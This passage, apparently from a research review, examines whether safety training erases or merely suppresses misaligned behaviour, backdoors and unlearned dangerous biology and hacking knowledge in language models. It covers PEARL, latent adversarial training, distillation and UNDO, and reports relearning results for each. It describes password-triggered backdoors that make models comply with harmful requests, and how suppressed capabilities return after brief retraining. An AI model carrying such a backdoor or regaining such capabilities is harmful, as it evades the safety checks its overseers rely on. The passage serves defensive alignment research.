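| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

The first row is labelled only "Base", but its scores before retraining match those of the original model, which had never trained on insecure code. All four corrected models became misaligned more slowly than the base model. If the old computation had survived behind a weak gate, they should have relearned it faster than the base model learned it. Erasure alone does not explain the result either, because a model that had lost the computation should have learned it at the same speed as the base model.

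The same problem arose with some of Monfils's rats, which learned a fear more slowly than rats that had never heard the tone. The corrective safety training probably made the models resist misalignment in general, and a strong gate could have the same effect. A fairer control would be an original model given the same safety training but never trained on insecure code.

Starting partway through a bad answer seemed to help. PEARL normally uses more attempts per question than ordinary reinforcement learning, so He and colleagues also compared versions that both used 24 attempts. After training on 18,000 examples of insecure code, the model given ordinary reinforcement learning produced misaligned answers 1.50% of the time, compared with 0.12% for the PEARL model, or about 12 answers out of 800 compared with one. This supports the idea that a behaviour should be active while training corrects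 it.

However, activity alone was not enough to make the change durable. Supervised fine-tuning from the same kind of cut-off answers was only slightly more durable than ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The corrections that followed the cut-off answers all began with the same sentence, which retracted the partial answer. The model may have learned to produce this sentence without changing the computation that led to the bad answer.

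The advantage of PEARL was less consistent for a behaviour with an obvious trigger. He and colleagues taught models to choose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when the prompt hinted at it. In GPT-OSS-20B, the hint changed a correct answer to the wrong one 70.3% of the time before correction, 5.9% after supervised fine-tuning, and 2.0% after PEARL. In a small check, the model's written reasoning also seldom led to the hinted answer, so the correction affected more than the final choice.

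Supervised fine-tuning and PEARL had both used prompts containing the hints, but the behaviour still returned when the researchers retrained GPT-OSS-20B on the 2,000 examples that had first taught it to follow hints. The rate of hint-following rose to 35.5% in the model treated with supervised fine-tuning and 21.8% in the one treated with PEARL. In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the effect of supervised fine-tuning lasted better than that of PEARL after retraining on the same number of examples. To know how much of the behaviour had survived, we would need to know how quickly an original model learns from these examples. The original GPT-OSS-20B already followed hints 26.1% of the time.

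Retraining on 6,000 unrelated mathematics and coding problems also brought back some hint-following in GPT-OSS-20B. The rate rose from 5.9% to 11.1% after supervised fine-tuning and from 2.0% to 4.1% after PEARL. This resembles reinstatement, but in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), harmless fine-tuning increased cue-following in the original model as well as in every corrected one. After subtracting the original's increase, the researchers found no clear relapse in any corrected version of Gemma, a Google model.

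### Activating the behaviour from inside

Latent adversarial training does not require researchers to know the trigger, because they provoke the behaviour by changing the network's internal activity. Suppose that the first part of the network, *f*, turns a prompt *x* into internal activity, and the second part, *g*, turns that activity into an answer. Each round of training has two steps:

1. Find a limited change δ that makes the bad answer as likely as possible from *g*(*f*(*x*) + δ).
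2. Adjust the network's weights to make the good answer more likely even with δ present.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models, each with a different backdoor password that made it comply with harmful requests. They trained the models without using the passwords. DPO alone had little effect on most of the backdoors and strengthened one, but DPO with the internal changes greatly weakened all five. For example, when given its password, the "SpyL4bb" model had a safety score (higher is safer) of −6.95 before training, −1.27 after DPO and 2.78 after DPO with the internal changes.

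The researchers also tried DPO with other people's guesses at the passwords. Four of the five models still scored well below zero when given the real password. This suggests that activating the harmful computation matters more than presenting something like its trigger.

For their relearning test, they used two unlearning methods, with and without latent adversarial training, to make a model worse at answering questions about potentially dangerous biology and hacking. They then retrained it on the same two examples up to 20 times. On average, this closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models when the unlearning had not included latent adversarial training, and 59.9% when it had.

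The experiment lacked a control model that had never learned this material, but that matters less here because two examples could not teach a model the answers to a broad test of biology or hacking. The model must have retained much of the knowledge. Latent adversarial training made it harder to recover but did not remove it. The internal changes made during training may not have activated everything the model knew, or the model may have learned a gate that resisted changes of that size.

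### The same outputs but faster relearning

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) report a result in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that is harder to reconcile with the candidate conditions. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages until the two models behaved almost identically. When they trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

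This comparison included a model that had never learned Korean, and the two models' outputs matched before retraining. The researchers found the same pattern with arithmetic when they compared models that had learned multiplication and division with models that had not.

Korean text was present during the correction, and any knowledge of Korean that affected the output produced an error. The knowledge survived anyway, so correcting a computation's output while it is active is not enough to overwrite it. Training may have matched the outputs in an easier way, and once they matched, no error remained to drive further changes.

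That explanation fits the third condition, but it is as hard to test as the claim that a reminder failed to destabilise a memory. This is because researchers can always attribute a surviving computation to a route they did not notice. To make the condition useful, they would need to identify the easier route before the relearning test and show that blocking it changes the result.

### Training a fresh network

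Another approach is to train a new network to copy the corrected outputs, which is known as distillation, and then discard the old network. When Lee and colleagues trained a network with random starting weights to copy the English-only model, it learned Korean at about the same speed as the model it had copied. The new network had no hidden knowledge of Korean from earlier training, and it could learn little Korean from the outputs it copied.

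Developers usually do not have a model that never learned the unwanted ability. The researchers therefore used three existing unlearning methods to suppress Korean or the unwanted arithmetic, then distilled each resulting model into a fresh one. The fresh models relearned the suppressed ability more slowly than the models they had copied, and some were almost as slow as a model trained without the unwanted material.

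How well distillation protected against relearning depended partly on how well the first model had been corrected. After one unlearning method, the arithmetic model still solved 6.8% of the unwanted problems and only 62% of the wanted ones. After another, it solved 1.3% of the unwanted problems and 80% of the wanted ones, and distillation gave more protection.

Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging a copy of the suppressed model and training it to recover the original's outputs. They call this method UNDO. It changes every weight by

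new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + αβ × random noise

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its old value and gains a small amount of noise. A larger α slowed relearning, but the network then needed more training to recover its useful abilities. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% as much computation.

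The method worked less well on the biology and hacking knowledge of Gemma-2-2B, a larger model. It slowed relearning, but performance on a general knowledge test fell by nearly 5%, and other methods balanced slower relearning against general performance about as well. The researchers attribute this to too little recovery training, which used 0.015% as much text as the original training.

A fresh network trained by distillation never has the old computation, so distillation does not overwrite it. UNDO comes closer to overwriting, but it weakens every computation and then rebuilds the ones needed to copy the suppressed model. These experiments involved knowledge and skills rather than backdoors. A fresh network should not acquire a backdoor if the backdoor's trigger never appears in the distillation text, but this needs to be tested.

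### A missing comparison

None of these studies appears to have compared corrections with and without the trigger and then measured relearning against a suitable control. Researchers could do this by teaching several copies of one model the same triggered behaviour, then correcting some with the trigger present, some without it and some with latent adversarial training. Control copies that had never learned the behaviour would receive the same corrective training. All the copies would then receive the same brief retraining.

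If a corrected model relearned the behaviour faster than its matching control learned it, part of the behaviour had probably survived the correction. If both learned at the same speed, overwriting would be more plausible, especially if unfamiliar prompts and direct activation also failed to restore the behaviour. The researchers could then repeat the correction in one context and in many to test whether mixed contexts leave less of the old computation, as they do in the linear example.
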